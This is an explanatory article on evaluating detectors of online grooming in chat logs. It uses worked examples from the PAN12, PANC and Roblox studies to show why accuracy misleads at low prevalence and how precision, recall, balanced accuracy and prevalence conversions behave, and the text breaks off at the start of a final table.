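# Evaluating detectors of rare predatory messages in chat logs: why accuracy misleads and which metrics to use instead

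## Chat logs, detectors and the four possible outcomes

In online grooming, an adult builds a child's trust, here through chat, in order to abuse the child sexually. Grooming detectors are programs that search chat logs for this process. Games and social media companies run them on the chat that passes through their systems, and researchers have also built them for police investigators, who have more logs than they can read. Detectors are hard to judge because nearly all chat is innocent, so a detector can be right about almost all of it and still miss the grooming.

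Police in England and Wales recorded 5,083 offences of sexual communication with a child in the year to mid-2020, and many such crimes go unreported (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021, *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*). An, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Integrated Solutions*, describe grooming as a staged process that runs from forming a relationship through emotional manipulation and the testing of boundaries to escalation. Its early stages are hard to tell from ordinary friendliness. They think computer scientists have mostly narrowed this process to a yes-or-no question about who is a predator. The measures explained here apply to that narrower question.

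### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector takes in a chat log, which is a sequence of messages, each with a text, a time and an author. It gives a risk score to a message, a conversation or a user, and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. Teams in PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), the competition that supplied most of the field's data, received chat logs and returned the IDs of users they took to be predators and the lines of chat they found most suspicious. A live system's output is closer to a queue of cases to review. Sentinel, the games platform Roblox's detector, scores single messages, builds a risk profile from them over time and passes the worrying cases to human analysts.

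What counts as a good result depends on who receives the output. Preuß, Bayha and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Identifying Online Grooming Chats Using CNN-based Feature Extraction*, assume the user is a police investigator who will check every flagged chat by hand and benefits mainly from having fewer chats to read. Vogt and colleagues want to interrupt grooming while it is happening, so their detector analyses a chat from its first message and should raise a warning before any harm occurs. An alert that arrives after the abuse may still help a prosecution, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

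### The four outcomes

An item is positive if it is actually predatory and negative if it is not. The detector either flags an item or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below describe a detector that has checked 10,000 conversations, 100 of them predatory. The prevalence (the share of all items that are positive) is therefore 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
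|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory | 80 true positives | 20 misses | 100 |
| Not predatory | 120 false alarms | 9,780 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all items = (80 + 9,780) ÷ 10,000 = 98.6%

Recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. It falls with every miss and takes no notice of false alarms:

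recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + misses) = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, so it tells a reviewer how often an alert will turn out to be real:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false alarms) = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector flags:

false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + true negatives) = 120 ÷ 9,900 = 1.2%

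F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average would:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ 1.20 = 0.53

So the same detector is 98.6% accurate, misses a fifth of the predatory conversations and is wrong in three out of five alerts. Accuracy and the false-positive rate look good because, unlike precision, recall and F1, they include the 9,780 true negatives, by far the largest cell in the table.

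Readers of published results most often misread the two measures that deal with false alarms. The false-positive rate divides the 120 false alarms by all the innocent conversations, while precision divides the 80 real finds by all 200 alerts. The same 120 mistakes can therefore be reported as a 1.2% false-positive rate or as 60% of alerts being wrong. Company statements often give only the more flattering figure. Roblox (2025), for example, reports that its voice-chat classifier, which looks for rule-breaking in general, has a 1% false-positive rate and a recall 92% higher than the first version's. Neither number shows how many of the alerts are right, and without the first version's recall, readers cannot tell how much rule-breaking the classifier catches.

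Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, set aside parts of the PAN training data with 60 predators among roughly 32,000 users. Their first detector scored every message and judged each user by their ten most suspicious messages. It found 56 of the predators, missed 4 and raised 93 false alarms. Its recall was therefore 93%, its precision 38% (56 out of 149 flagged users) and its F1 0.54. Although the false-positive rate was only about 0.3%, most of the flagged users were innocent.

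They then added a second classifier, which pooled everything a user had written, and gave it the larger weight. The detector sometimes flagged both people in a chat, probably because the person being groomed picks up some of the predator's vocabulary, so they wrote a rule to keep only the one more likely to be the predator. The full system found 51 predators, missed 9 and raised 3 false alarms, for a precision of 94%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of 0.89 (the paper gives 0.90, perhaps because of rounding). F1 improved greatly, but the system missed five more predators than the first detector had, so someone running a children's chat service might reasonably hesitate to choose it. On the competition's test data, the finished system flagged 170 users, 152 of them correctly. Its precision was 89%, but its recall fell to 60%.

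### What counts as one item

The invented table uses conversations as its unit, but it could equally have used messages, users, or segments, which are stretches cut from a longer chat and classified separately. The choice of unit changes the prevalence, and therefore every measure that depends on prevalence.

Peersman and colleagues scored their first detector both by message and by user. By message, it caught 11,153 of the 15,702 messages that predators had written and wrongly flagged 53,563 others, a recall of 71% and a precision of 17%. By user, the same scores gave the 93% recall and 38% precision above, because averaging over a person's ten most suspicious messages smooths out many single mistakes. One team's message-level F1 therefore shouldn't be compared with another team's user-level F1, since they measure different tasks.

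In the PAN competition itself, skill on one unit hardly carried over to the other. The team that ranked first at naming predators, with a score of 0.93, scored 0.0002 at picking out their suspicious lines. The winners on lines, with 0.48, came seventh on users. (PAN used two relatives of F1 here, one that favours precision and one that favours recall, so the two columns of scores are not on the same scale. The rankings are comparable.)

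Each unit also needs its own labels, and some are more reliable than others. Whether a user is a predator is clear, at least where there has been a conviction. Preuß and colleagues based their conversation labels on the user labels, counting every conversation with a predator in it as positive. Predators also make small talk, so a detector can be marked as missing a grooming conversation when it ignores a conversation that was only small talk. Labels for single messages are the most doubtful. Vogt and colleagues did not use them because where grooming begins is, in their words, "highly subjective". Preuß and colleagues did label messages, with two people judging each part of the data, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so 0.79 is good agreement but leaves a fair number of disputed messages.

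### PAN12 and PANC

Most published results use the data from that competition, known as PAN12, which can still be downloaded as *PAN12 Deception Detection* (2012). Its predatory chats come from the Perverted Justice Foundation, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children in chat rooms and published their conversations with the men they caught. No real child appears in these chats, which is one of several weaknesses of the data as a test. The organisers took the non-predatory chats from IRC, an old system of public chat channels, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some of these are sexual conversations between consenting adults, which makes the task usefully harder.

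The organisers split the chats wherever there was a pause of more than 25 minutes, and meant to drop any piece longer than 150 messages. A "conversation" in the PAN literature is therefore a segment of a chat, and one predator's exchanges with one supposed child may be spread over dozens of them. The training set has 66,914 conversations and 97,671 users, 142 of them predators. The test set is more than twice as large.

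PAN12's segments are short and in no order, so they can't be used to measure how early in a chat a detector would have raised an alarm. Vogt and colleagues assembled PANC in 2021 to address this. It combines 497 complete predator chats from ChatCoder2, an older collection that also drew on Perverted Justice, with the negative segments of PAN12. Vogt and colleagues had no complete innocent chats, and to measure precision and recall they cut the predator chats into segments as well.

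| Data | Unit | Items | Positive | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN12, training part | users | 97,671 | 142 | 0.15% |
| PAN12, training part | segments | 66,914 | 2,015 | 3.0% |
| PAN12, test part | users | 218,702 | 254 | 0.12% |
| PAN12, test part | segments | 155,128 | 3,737 | 2.4% |
| PANC, whole | segments | 32,510 | 3,179 | 9.78% |
| PANC, test part | segments | 13,159 | 1,426 | 10.84% |

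Across both parts of PAN12, 2.58% of segments are grooming. Predators make up a far smaller share of users, because 95% of users in the training part appear in only one conversation, while the most active predator appears in 182. A detector that missed that predator would miss 1 of 142 predators if the evaluator counted users, but 9% of positives if the evaluator counted segments.

PANC's higher prevalence comes from how the data was filtered, not from how common grooming is. Vogt and colleagues removed segments with fewer than 6 or more than 150 messages and segments that did not have exactly two authors, which left about 29,000 of PAN12's roughly 216,000 negatives. This has the same effect on prevalence as downsampling, which means deliberately removing negatives so that positives make up a larger share. Precision measured on PANC therefore applies to data in which about one segment in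 ten is grooming.

### The scale of a live platform

PAN's organisers kept the share of predatory conversations low to be realistic, but figures from live traffic suggest that it was still far too high. Roblox reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day in 2025. It also reported that its systems found violations of any kind in as little as 0.01% of about a trillion pieces of text, voice and image content from February to December 2024, and grooming is only one kind of violation.

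The message count may be too high for 2026. Roblox has required users to pass a facial age check to chat since January of that year, and 57% of its daily users had completed one by the summer, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team*. The company acknowledged that the checks at first reduced communication on the platform.

Prevalence can still be roughly estimated. According to US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026), Roblox reported 65,381 suspected cases of child sexual exploitation in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. That was more than double the 2024 figure. Roblox users sent about 2.2 trillion chat messages in 2025, or about 34 million for every report. One report can cover many messages, and some reports may concern something other than grooming by chat. But if every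 report represented a whole grooming chat of 2,075 messages, the average length of the complete predator chats in PANC, those chats would total about 136 million messages, or 0.006% of the year's chat. In PAN12's training part, conversations involving a predator contain 4.52% of the messages. For Roblox to match that share, unreported grooming would have to contain about 700 times as many messages as the reported cases.

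## Why accuracy favours a detector that flags nothing

A formula built from recall and the false-positive rate shows how accuracy changes as positives become rarer. The true positives equal recall times the number of positives. The true negatives equal (1 − false-positive rate) times the number of negatives. Dividing both by the total number of items gives

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate)

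Accuracy is a weighted mean of recall and specificity, with prevalence setting the weights, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. For the invented detector at 1% prevalence, accuracy is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.988, or 0.008 + 0.978. Recall contributes only 0.8 of the 98.6 percentage points, so accuracy would still be 97.8% if the detector missed every predatory conversation.

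A rule that flags nothing has a recall of zero and a false-positive rate of zero, so its accuracy is 1 − prevalence. The next table compares it with a detector whose recall stays at 80% and false-positive rate at 1.2% as predatory conversations become rarer.

| Prevalence | Points from positives | Points from negatives | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0 | 49.4 | 89.4% | 50.0% |
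| 10% | 8.0 | 88.9 | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 97.8 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 98.7 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The detector's accuracy rises down the table although the detector has not improved. At some prevalence between 10% and 1%, the rule that flags nothing becomes more accurate than the detector. In the PAN12 training set, where 0.15% of users are predators, a rule that calls nobody a predator is 99.85% accurate. A perfect detector would score only 0.15 percentage points higher, and both would round to 100%.

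Compared with a rule that flags nothing, each true positive from a detector removes one error and each false alarm adds one. The detector is therefore more accurate than the rule only if its true positives outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision must be above 50%. The first user-level detector of Peersman and colleagues had a precision of 38% and made 97 errors, while flagging nobody would have produced only 60, one for each missed predator. The detector found most of the predators, but its accuracy was lower because accuracy counts a missed predator and an innocent user sent to review as equal errors.

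Weather forecasters argued about this problem in 1884. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, and 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley predicted 100 tornadoes and was right about 28, so his precision was well under 50%.

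### Eight results from Roblox chat

Accuracy also favours a detector that flags nothing when language models are applied to real children's chat. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and two co-authors, 2026) uses about 2 million messages from 105,214 users, transcribed from recordings of public chat in four popular Roblox games during 2024 and 2025. Roblox's filter masks words before a message appears on screen, so the recordings show what the filter let through. The researchers split the transcripts into blocks of 50 lines and called each block a conversation, though one block may contain several players' exchanges.

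Two annotators labelled a random sample of 2,000 blocks and settled disagreements by discussion. After they excluded 33 blocks that were not in English, 1,680 safe and 287 unsafe conversations remained, an unsafe prevalence of 14.6%. The team used these labels to test four open-weight language models. Anyone can download and run such models, so no chat had to leave the team's computers. Each model classified the conversations twice, once from instructions alone (zero-shot) and once from instructions with worked examples (few-shot).

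The models could answer "absolutely unsafe", "possibly unsafe", "possibly safe" or "absolutely safe". The team scored every answer except "absolutely safe" as unsafe because they wanted to miss as little as possible. That choice raises both recall and the number of false alarms. The worked examples seem to have come from the same labelled conversations, including ones the models had got wrong, so the few-shot results may slightly overstate performance.

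| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything safe | none | 85.4% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Phi-4 | few-shot | 80.7% | 42.2% | 35.5% | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | zero-shot | 79.4% | 40.1% | 32.1% | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | few-shot | 74.0% | 71.4% | 31.9% | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | zero-shot | 69.5% | 73.5% | 26.1% | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | zero-shot | 66.2% | 46.3% | 20.3% | 0.28 |
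| Llama4 | few-shot | 64.9% | 59.6% | 22.6% | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | few-shot | 43.9% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 0.31 |
| Llama4 | zero-shot | 41.2% | 81.5% | 17.3% | 0.28 |

The top row is calculated from the labels and does not appear in the paper. Flagging nothing gives an accuracy of 1,680 ÷ 1,967, or 85.4%, which is higher than all eight results. A model needs a precision above 50% to exceed that accuracy, and the highest precision in the table is 35.5%.

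Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing among the models. The two most accurate results, both from Phi-4, have the lowest recall, and the two least accurate have the highest. Phi-4 with examples missed 166 of the 287 unsafe conversations, while Llama4 and Mistral 7B reached a recall above 80% by flagging about two thirds of all conversations.

Kaushik and Hasan chose gpt-oss-120b with examples, which had the highest F1. Its percentages correspond to 205 unsafe conversations found, 82 missed and about 437 false alarms. It therefore made about 519 errors, while labelling every conversation safe would have produced 287. The model was still useful. The team ran it on all 38,856 blocks and reviewed 440 conversations, all of which it had labelled "absolutely unsafe". Of these, 322 were unsafe, and Roblox's filter had let all of them through.

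In this study, "unsafe" covers grooming as well as profanity, bullying, threats, hate speech, talk of self-harm, sexual content and requests for personal details. The model's explanations mentioned grooming in 1,255 blocks (3.2%), and reviewers agreed in 54 of the 80 they checked. If that proportion held throughout, about 2.2% of blocks would contain grooming, and a rule that never reported grooming would be about 98% accurate. This estimate is loose because the model missed some cases and the reviewers, who didn't know the speakers' ages, could judge only whether behaviour was suspicious, not whether an adult was approaching a child. The 2.2% figure is also far above the 0.006% of messages estimated earlier from Roblox's reports to the authorities, partly because one suspicious exchange makes a whole 50-line block positive.

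### Balanced accuracy

The simplest repair is to stop prevalence from setting the weights. Balanced accuracy gives positives and negatives half the weight each:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

Under balanced accuracy, a rule that flags nothing scores (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or 50%. A rule that flags everything gets the same score, as does random guessing on average. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy a detector would have if its results were rescaled to make both classes equally common.

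Opitz also explains balanced accuracy as a series of bets. A bettor stakes one coin on the class of each item, and a bookmaker pays fair odds, so a correct bet returns the total number of items divided by the number in that item's class. In PAN12's training part, a correct bet returns 688 coins for a predator and 1.0015 for an innocent user. Betting "innocent" on every user returns exactly the total stake, and the bettor profits only if balanced accuracy is above 50%.

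The idea goes back to the tornado dispute, when the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in late 1884 that forecasts be scored by recall minus the false-positive rate. This gave Finley 0.523, on a scale where forecasting "no tornado" every time gets zero. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled, which makes Finley's score (1 + 0.523) ÷ 2, or 76%. Balanced accuracy also changes the order of the Roblox results. By calculation from the published figures, gpt-oss-120b with examples comes first at about 73%, Phi-4 with examples falls to about 65%, and labelling everything safe drops from first place to last.

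Balanced accuracy ignores prevalence, so it cannot show how many false alarms a detector will raise in use. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 94.5% whether predatory chats are half of the data or one in a million. If it scored each of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages separately, it would raise about 61 million false alarms a day. Baygin and colleagues calculated that, for a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, balanced accuracy stays at 85% as prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, while the share of alerts that are correct drops from 89% to under 1%.

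Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-positive rate, although the two involve very different numbers of chats. The three invented detectors below each checked a million chats, 1,000 of them predatory, and all have a balanced accuracy of 94.5%.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Predatory chats found | Predatory chats missed | False alarms |
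|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 990 | 10 | 99,900 |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| 89.1% | 0.1% | 891 | 109 | 999 |

Few moderation teams could use the detector in the top row, which finds 99 more predatory chats than the one in the bottom row but raises nearly 99,000 more false alarms. Real models differ in the same way. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of image models that look for damage to power lines, includes a proof that models with identical balanced accuracy can err mainly by missing defects or mainly by reporting defects that aren't there. The benchmark includes models of both kinds, and others that lose most of their points by declining to answer.

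Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition for software that spots early cancer in images of the oesophagus. They warn that a detector can have good balanced accuracy and still raise a prohibitive number of false alarms. One of their three measures was therefore precision at 90% recall, calculated with 100 normal images for every cancerous one. Several of the 11 teams separated the two kinds of image well overall, but precision stayed low for most of them. Balanced accuracy can expose a grooming detector that flags nothing, but a good score doesn't show that a detector is usable.

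### Recovering prevalence from published figures

Many papers report accuracy without saying how common the positives were, which leaves the reader with no baseline. If the paper also gives precision and recall, the reader can work it out. Misses make up a share of all items equal to prevalence × (1 − recall). Each true positive comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision false alarms, so false alarms make up prevalence × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The two shares add up to 1 − accuracy, and therefore

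prevalence = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012) give an equivalent formula in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*. They used a set of such conversions to make 601 models for predicting faulty program code, from 42 studies, comparable.

The message-level classifier of Peersman and colleagues is a good case to try it on. On the first of their two validation sets it had an accuracy of 64.6%, a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.77:

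prevalence = 0.354 ÷ (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.86 ÷ 0.14) = 0.354 ÷ 4.96 = 7.1%

Flagging nothing would therefore have been about 93% accurate. On the second set, the classifier's accuracy of 76.9%, precision of 0.23 and recall of 0.67 imply a prevalence of 9.0%, so flagging nothing would have been 91% accurate. The classifier was far less accurate than flagging nothing, although someone who saw only its accuracies might think it mediocre but better than a coin toss. It was still worth keeping as the first stage of the larger system.

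Applying the formula to the Roblox table also reveals a discrepancy that the paper doesn't mention. Six of the eight results give a prevalence of 14.4%, not the 14.6% that the labels imply. That fits 287 unsafe conversations out of about 2,000 rather than 1,967. Perhaps the models also scored the 33 non-English blocks that the annotators had set aside. The baseline would then be 85.6% instead of 85.4%, which doesn't affect the comparison.

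Rounding limits how exact such calculations can be. If precision is printed as 0.01, the true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the recovered prevalence is uncertain by a factor of three. Papers that report the false-positive rate instead of precision allow a similar calculation, because accuracy lies between recall and 1 − false-positive rate, at a point that depends on the prevalence. Baygin and colleagues tried this with an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. At two decimal places, these figures are consistent with any prevalence up to 20%, while four decimal places narrow the range to 9.9–10.1%. Averaging scores over several test runs can also make the calculation unreliable, since the averages need not correspond to any single set of counts.

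When a paper gives the number of positives and negatives tested, readers can check its scores more strictly. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a search for whole-number counts of true positives and true negatives that would reproduce every reported score after rounding. If none exist, either a score or the description of the test is wrong. Their free Python package, mlscorecheck, runs the search, but a calculator may be enough to find a small error. The main text of the Roblox study gives the chosen model's precision as 31.39%, while its appendix gives 31.93%. Only the appendix figure, combined with a recall of 71.43%, produces the F1 of 44.13% reported in both places.

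## How precision falls as predatory chats become rarer

A published precision holds only for the prevalence at which someone measured it. Out of N items, a detector finds N × prevalence × recall positives and raises N × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate false alarms. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

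This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is the detector's flag, which changes the chance that an item is predatory from the prevalence to the precision.

The next table applies the formula to a million items and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half the alerts would be correct.

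| Prevalence | Predatory items found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 99.0% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.009% |

Most items are negative in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes down the table, while the number of correct alerts drops tenfold at each step. Nine out of ten alerts are real in the top row, but in the bottom row a reviewer would read about 112 alerts for each real one, even though accuracy is slightly higher.

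Half of a detector's alerts are correct when false alarms equal true detections, which happens when the false-positive rate is prevalence × recall ÷ (1 − prevalence). When positives are rare and recall is high, that rate is close to the prevalence. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give the same rule of thumb from network security. With one positive for every hundred negatives, half the alerts from a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate are false.

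Better recall helps very little at low prevalence. At 0.1%, raising the detector's recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving its false-positive rate lifts precision to 15.3%. The formula can be rearranged to make this easier to see:

real alerts ÷ false alarms = (positives ÷ negatives) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The last factor is 90 for the detector in the table, so an alert multiplies the odds that an item is predatory by 90. If 0.006% of items were positive, the rough share estimated earlier for Roblox messages, there would be about 16,700 negatives for each positive, and the detector would raise about 185 false alarms for each correct alert.

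### A detector that was perfect on one set of dates

Few evaluators see this fall in precision directly, because they rarely know which of a live detector's flags are correct. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had that information for a detector that treated each sudden move in the price of an American share-index future as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars gave the true dates of the announcements.

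The detector was tested on three sets of dates. Every date in the first set had a Federal Reserve announcement, so a false alarm was impossible and precision was 100%. The second set was first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, and precision was 91%. The third set was business days 6 to 16 of each month, only 10.5% of which had an inflation report, and precision was 18.3%.

Bayes' rule gives a precision of 17.7% on the third set, using that set's prevalence and recall and a false-positive rate of 36% worked out from the detector's design. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%. The detector had always fired on about a third of days without an announcement, but the first two sets contained too few such days to reveal it. Testing a grooming detector mostly on predatory chats would hide its false positives in the same way.

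### The same grooming detector with fewer positives

Two tests of one detector design on the PANC data show how precision falls for grooming. In the design, which Vogt and colleagues built in 2021, a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, checks a window of the latest 50 messages in a chat, moving forward one message at a time. The detector raises an alert when the classifier labels at least five of the last ten windows as grooming, so that a single odd passage doesn't set off an alarm.

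PANC's test set has 1,426 positive and 11,733 negative segments. On this set, the version built on the mid-sized BERT-base had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, so it found about 1,369 positives and raised about 300 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 2.6%.

An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, retrained the same design and tested it on the same 11,733 negatives but only 69 positives. The detector found all 69 with a precision of 0.215, which implies 321 alerts, 252 of them false, and a false-positive rate of 2.1%. It raised slightly fewer false alarms than in 2021, but its precision fell by almost three quarters because the test set had about one-twentieth as many positives.

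The other two versions of BERT give a similar result. The counts and rates in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Precision, 1,426 positives | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision, 69 positives | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 173 | 1.5% | 0.217 | 249 | 2.1% |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 300 | 2.6% | 0.215 | 252 | 2.1% |
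| MobileBERT | 0.69 | 609 | 5.2% | 0.119 | 511 | 4.4% |

The comparison is imperfect because retraining changes a model, and the 2021 figures are averages over three training runs that gave different results. For BERT-base, the reported spread in precision corresponds to a range of about 220 to 390 false alarms. One of the three BERT-large runs went badly, so the BERT-large row is the least reliable.

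The tests also counted positives differently. Vogt and colleagues used segments of about 65 messages, whereas An and colleagues used complete predator chats, which average about 2,050 messages. The longer chats give the detector many more chances to raise an alert, which probably helps to explain the perfect recall. The negatives were the same short segments in both tests, so the false-positive rates are comparable, and these rates differed far less between the tests than precision did.

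In the 2025 test, too, flagging nothing would have been more accurate than using BERT-base. BERT-base found every predator chat but made 252 errors on 11,802 chats, for an accuracy of 97.9%. Flagging nothing would have produced 69 errors, for an accuracy of 99.4%. An and colleagues also trained two detectors of their own with labels for single messages. Counted by chat, these had a precision of 63% and 55%, so they were more accurate than flagging nothing, but by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

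### What downsampling does to a published result

The second of those detectors, SCoRL, learned by trial and error when to raise an alert. An and colleagues tested it on all 11,733 negatives and then on a random sample of 690, ten for each positive, a ratio they took from earlier work. Precision was 0.475 with all the negatives and 0.819 with the sample, while recall stayed at 0.983. F1 was also higher with the sample.

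Both precision figures count as errors nine alerts that came at the wrong moment in a predator chat. The published scores are also consistent with 56 false alarms on innocent chats in the full test and 4 in the smaller one. If alerts were judged only by whether the chat was predatory, precision would have risen from 55% to 94%. The detector itself had not improved, since its false-positive rate was 0.5% in the full test and 0.6% in the smaller one. Precision rose because the evaluators had removed most of the innocent chats that triggered false alarms.

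An and colleagues published both results, so readers can see the effect, but many papers give only the result on reduced data. Brabec and Machlica accept downsampling for training, where it can help a model learn a rare class, but they say that precision computed on a downsampled test set is misleading, as are scores calculated from that precision.

### From messages to users

Changing the unit can improve precision even when it makes positives rarer. Peersman and colleagues' system, described earlier, shows this stage by stage.

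| Stage | Unit | Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | messages | 11,153 of 15,702 | 53,563 | 17% |
| Same scores, pooled by user | users | 56 of 60 | 93 | 38% |
| Separate user classifier | users | 49 of 60 | 7 | 88% |
| Weighted mix of the two | users | 51 of 60 | 10 | 84% |
| Mix, with one user dropped from flagged pairs | users | 51 of 60 | 3 | 94% |

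The message classifier was trained on about 41,000 messages from predators and 44,000 from other people. Because predators' messages made up nearly half of its training data, it probably became quick to flag messages. Judging from its published accuracy, it wrongly flagged about 30% of innocent messages.

Pooling the scores by user made positives much rarer, from about 8% of messages to 0.19% of users (60 of about 32,000). Rarer positives alone would have sharply lowered precision, but it more than doubled because the false-positive rate fell about a hundredfold, to 0.3%. In the rearranged formula, a flag multiplied the odds that a message was positive by about 2.4 and the odds that a user was positive by about 320.

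The last stage, the rule for flagged pairs, relied on the fact that no conversation in the data contains more than one predator. On the competition's test data, the rule cut the list from 188 users to 170. The 18 false alarms that remained came from about 218,000 innocent users, or about one in 12,000.

A live service can pool by user too, but it has to allow for how much each person writes. Roblox found a plain average unsuitable for Sentinel because a few worrying messages barely change the average across hundreds of harmless ones. Sentinel instead measures skewness, which is high when most of a user's scores are low and a few are much higher. It also corrects for message volume, since very talkative users send more suspicious-looking messages by chance and would otherwise trigger false alarms.

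### How errors add up over a long chat

Chance matches matter most in detectors that flag a whole chat because of one message. Suppose such a detector wrongly flags each innocent message with probability f, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly flags an innocent chat of n messages is then

chat-level false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1%, or one message in a thousand, the chat-level rate is 3.5% for a chat of 36 messages, the average length of PANC's negative segments. It rises to 9.5% for 100 messages, 63% for 1,000, and 87% for 2,075, the average length of PANC's complete predator chats. To keep the rate at 5% for chats of 2,075 messages, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 40,000.

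Real errors tend to cluster, because a couple who flirt will set off the detector repeatedly while two people who discuss homework may never do so. The actual rates would therefore be lower than the formula gives, but they would still grow with chat length. The 2021 detector's 2.6% false-positive rate was measured on short segments, and Vogt and colleagues point out that they cannot estimate how often it would raise a false warning in a full innocent chat. A chat between two friends that lasts for years would give the detector thousands of opportunities to raise one.

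The rule for combining a classifier's judgements on parts of a conversation can matter as much as the classifier itself. In *Luring as a Proxy*, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) trained classifiers on other kinds of manipulative language, such as threats and persuasion, and tested them on 500 predator conversations and 500 ordinary ones. They cut each conversation into as many as 25 overlapping windows. One classifier trained on persuasive dialogue was 94% accurate when most windows had to be flagged for the conversation to count as predatory, but only 56% accurate when one flagged window was enough. Its scores imply that the one-window rule wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten ordinary conversations.

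By contrast, a classifier trained on threatening language rose from 81% to 99% under the one-window rule, presumably because it flagged few windows of any kind. The test used equal numbers of predatory and ordinary conversations, so neither figure is an estimate of precision in live chat.

### Converting precision to another prevalence

Someone who knows the prevalence in a published test and has an estimate for their own platform can convert the published precision. As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) sets out, a change in the share of positives alters precision but leaves recall and the false-positive rate alone. Each true positive can therefore be given a new weight, and each false alarm another. Brabec and Machlica write the conversion in counts, and the same thing in terms of precision is

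converted precision = a × precision ÷ [a × precision + b × (1 − precision)]

where a is the real prevalence divided by the test prevalence, and b is (1 − real prevalence) divided by (1 − test prevalence).

The two BERT-base tests can be used to check this conversion. In 2021, precision was 0.82 at a prevalence of 10.84%. The 2025 test had a prevalence of 0.585%, so a, the ratio of the new predatory share to the old, is 0.054, and b, the same ratio for the non-predatory share, is 1.115. The converted precision is 0.044 ÷ (0.044 + 0.201), or 18%. An and colleagues measured 21.5%, so the converted figure is 3.5 percentage points too low, whereas the unconverted figure would have been about 60 points too high.

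The next table converts four published results to lower or higher prevalences. One comes from *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025), in which Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues studied how to train such detectors without collecting private chats. They also set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on PANC to protect innocent people from accusation. Their row shows the conventionally trained model, which had 83% recall.

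| Detector | Unit | Test prevalence | Published precision | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
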